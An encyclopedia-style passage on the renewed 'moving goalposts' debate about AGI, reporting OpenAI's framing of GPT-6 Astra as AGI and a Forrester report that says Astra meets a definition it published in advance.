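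Since September 2026 the charge of moving the goalposts has returned in a different form. At the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), from the consultancy Forrester, accuses the industry of having stretched the definition of AGI for years and declares that Astra meets the definition Forrester published 13 months earlier. Forrester sells advice on how to prepare for AGI, so it has an interest in announcing it, but it set its definition in advance and kept to it, as people who complain about moving goalposts want everyone to do.

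Astra uses one set of weights for everything it does, so the old objection to AlphaZero, that it needed separately trained weights for each game, does not apply. People now disagree about which tasks a system must do to count as general, and how well it must do them.
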